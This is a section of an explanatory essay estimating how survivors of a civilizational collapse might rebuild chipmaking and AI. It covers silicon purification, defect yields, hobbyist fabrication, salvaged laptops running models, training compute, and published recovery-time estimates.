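Making a chip starts with purifying silicon until almost nothing else is left. Workers first heat quartz with carbon in an electric furnace at about 2,000°C, which gives silicon that is 98% or 99% pure. A society with hydropower and charcoal could do this. To purify the silicon further, workers turn it into a gas, distill it repeatedly and let it settle on hot rods. Modern chips need silicon with fewer than about one foreign atom per billion. Chipmakers control silicon's electrical behavior by adding tiny amounts of boron or phosphorus, sometimes less than one atom per million, and stray atoms would swamp the effect.

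Next, they melt the pure silicon in a quartz crucible, dip in a small seed crystal and slowly pull it out while rotating it. The silicon freezes onto the seed as a single crystal, which they slice into wafers and polish. It needs to be a single crystal because boundaries between crystals would block or leak current.

Workers then use lithography to print the circuit onto the wafer. They shine light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, then etch the wafer where the coating washes off. They dope the wafer with the boron or phosphorus by heating it in a gas or firing atoms into it. Finally, they add metal wiring. An early processor needed only a few masks, while a leading-edge chip needs dozens of masks and more than a thousand steps.

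Dust limits how large a working chip can be. If harmful defects fall at random, with an average of *D* on each square centimeter, the share of chips of area *A* that have none is

*Y* = e^(−*DA*).

A crude factory could make small, simple chips long before it could make anything like an AI chip, because larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. With one defect per square centimeter, 89% of chips the size of Intel's first processor (0.12 square centimeters) would work, compared with about one in 3,400 chips the size of Nvidia's H100 (about 8 square centimeters). Designers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip, but this wouldn't be enough to make up for dirty air or impure water.

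### What known answers would shorten

Civilization took 75 years to get from the transistor to an AI chip the first time. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The table also shows how many chips would have to run at full speed for a year to do that many.

| Year | Device | Transistors | Operations per second, roughly | Chip-years to train GPT-3 |
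|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | First transistor | 1 | – | – |
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | 10⁵ | 100 billion |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 3.1 million | 10⁸ | 100 million |
| About 2011 | Four-core desktop processor | 1 billion | 10¹¹ | 100,000 |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | 10¹⁵ | 10 |

The comparison flatters the early chips, whose operations used much smaller numbers.

Survivors could skip some of the original trial and error. They would know which transistor designs to build, that silicon works better than the germanium used in the first transistors, and that shrinking transistors keeps improving chips for decades. A society with the industry of the 1940s might therefore reach the 1971 chip in about ten years instead of 24.

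Later stages would be harder to shorten. ASML's most advanced lithography machine has about 100,000 parts from thousands of companies. Knowing that such a machine is possible removes the risk that the research fails, but survivors would still have to make the mirrors, lasers and vacuum pumps, and the tools that make those. The Soviet Union had American chips to copy and more than 250 million people, yet its chips stayed years behind. That was partly because American chips kept improving, a problem survivors would not face. But export controls also cut the Soviet Union off from the best Western machines and materials, and survivors would have no foreign suppliers at all.

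A leading-edge chip industry also needs many customers. The world spends about 0.6% of its output on chips. If 80 million survivors eventually each produced $10,000 of goods and services a year, the same share would be about $5 billion a year. A single leading-edge fab costs several times that and becomes outdated within several years. A government could spend far more than 0.6%, but it would also have to pay for the fab's suppliers.

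Population growth may therefore limit the speed of recovery. Making leading-edge chips may require an economy of about a billion people, which is close to the population of today's rich countries. If so, 80 million survivors would need about 130 years to reach that population at 2% annual growth, or 250 years at 1%. Nobody knows the true minimum population. Robots could lower it, but survivors would need chips to make the robots.

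### How far a workshop gets

Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, showed that one person can make simple chips at home. Zeloof made them in a family garage as a teenager, and in 2021 produced one with 100 transistors and features about 10 micrometers across, similar in size to those on the Intel 4004. Zeloof had no clean room, and much of the equipment was homemade or secondhand. But Zeloof started with industrial wafers that already carried some of the necessary layers, and had electricity, commercial chemicals and the internet.

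A workshop that could make 100-transistor chips would still be far from rebuilding modern computing. If half of those chips worked, and each transistor failed independently, only about one in 8 million chips with 2,300 transistors would work (0.5²³). Wiring many small chips together, as computer makers did in the 1960s, would be a better approach. It could produce calculators and factory controllers, but not modern AI.

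For most purposes, salvaging computer parts would be easier than making new ones. Collapse OS, an operating system that the programmer Virgil Dupras began publishing in 2019, is designed for salvaged parts. It runs on very simple processors such as the Z80 from 1976, which people can find in old electronics and solder by hand. It can also rebuild itself from source code and program other chips. Survivors could use such machines to regulate a generator, a furnace or a water pump.

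A Z80 processor can normally address only 64 kilobytes of memory. A small language model with a billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 500 megabytes, nearly 8,000 times as much. Running such a model would require salvaging much newer computers.

### Would salvaged AI help?

Survivors who found a working laptop could run an existing AI model without having to train one. A model with 8 billion parameters fits into about 4 gigabytes, and an ordinary laptop can run it on power from a single solar panel. Many people already have copies of such open-weight models. A model could translate a foreign manual, suggest a diagnosis or work out the steps from a village forge to a steelworks. Dartnell finds this kind of help missing from libraries.

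An AI model running on a laptop would also make mistakes, and survivors would have few ways to catch them before a boiler burst or a crop failed. Models that fit on a laptop are weaker than the best ones, and the 2025 laboratory trial is a reason to doubt how much they would help novices. Books and a few people with practical experience would still matter more than the model in the first years.

The larger problem is that the surviving computers would wear out. Suppose that a million laptops survive and that 10% of the remaining ones fail each year. About 42,000 would still work after thirty years and about 5,000 after fifty. If people stored them well and only 5% failed each year, about 77,000 would still work after fifty years. Storage drives can also lose data when left without power, so people would need to copy the AI models regularly. AI could be very useful to the first generation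 or two, but unless recovery was quick, it would probably disappear before anyone could make new computers to run it.

At first, people could train new models on salvaged chips. Even if only one in 10,000 of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 still worked, together they would be equivalent to about 2,000 H100s. These could train GPT-3 in about two days in theory, and within about a week in practice. Running and cooling them would take about two megawatts, which a small dam could supply, and engineers would have to keep them connected. But there would be little need to train GPT-3, because people could copy a better existing model.

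Training a large model would be harder on chips that survivors made themselves. With chips that perform 10¹¹ operations a second, training GPT-3 would take about 100,000 chip-years at full speed, or two to three times that in practice. In 2010 the world bought nearly a million personal computers a day, so a society with the chip industry of around that year could easily train such a model. A society with the chips of 1993 would need to run 100 million of them for a year and could not keep the model in memory.

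Knowledge that survives a collapse may help more with training AI than with anything else. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, it would halve nine times between 2020 and 2026, which would reduce 100,000 chip-years to about 200. The real saving could be smaller, because some of the improvements may work only on large computers. But if the methods survived on paper, a recovering society could have useful AI decades earlier in its technological development than the first civilization did.

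Transformative AI would still be a long way off. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than 10²⁶ operations, hundreds of times as many as GPT-3's. A single chip performing 10¹¹ operations a second would take over 30 million years to do that many.

### How long recovery might take

Published recovery times range from ten years to tens of thousands, mostly because they start and end in different places:

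| Source | Recovery | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A reader of Rodriguez's draft | Collapse to 20th-century technology | Under 10 years |
| Blanco and colleagues | Collapse to the end of dormancy | 0–100 years |
| A Happier World | 99% dead to today's level | Possibly centuries |
| Jehn | Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years |
| Jehn | Hunting and gathering to industrial society | 3,400–8,500 years |
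| Rodriguez, best guess | Collapse to industrial society | 100–3,700 years |
| Rodriguez, pessimistic | Collapse to industrial society | 1,000–33,000 years |

The reader assumed that billions of people survive, with power equipment and books all around them. Jehn went to the other extreme and added up how long each stage of development took the first time, when nobody had an example to copy. Jehn notes that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in fifty years by using technology that other countries had already developed. Survivors would have the plans, but no other countries to sell them machines or buy their goods, so fifty years is optimistic for them and 500 is probably pessimistic.

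Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*. They chose the recovery delays to fit each story and acknowledge that the delays have no empirical basis, so these figures are not estimates of how long recovery would take. In one future, a society uses up its resources in 240 years, lies dormant for 100 and then recovers only a tenth of its resources, which last 24 years. Dormancy and partial recovery then repeat, leaving the society active for 38% of the 1,000 years. That percentage follows from the chosen numbers, so it is not evidence for them.

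None of these estimates includes the rebuilding of an advanced chip industry. Adding the history of chips and the limits of a small population gives these rough judgments:

| Situation after the collapse | Return of 20th-century industry | Chips like those of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Billions alive, some regions soon restore power | 10–30 years | 30–80 years |
| About 80 million alive, literate farming towns | 50–200 years | 150–400 years |
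| Fewer than a million alive, most skills lost | Centuries to millennia | Millennia, if ever |

The second row's estimate is shorter than Rodriguez's best guess because it assumes that literacy and some technical skill survive. If the grace period ended in fighting that destroyed the towns where people kept machines running, the third row would be a better guide, even with many more survivors.

A recovered society might also have different aims. Belfield, commenting on the video about MacAskill's book, thought the political and ethical systems of a recovered world mattered more than whether it recovered. Such a world might refuse to build advanced AI. But Rodriguez doubts that a taboo on technology could last for centuries among many separate groups, because any group that broke it would gain an advantage.
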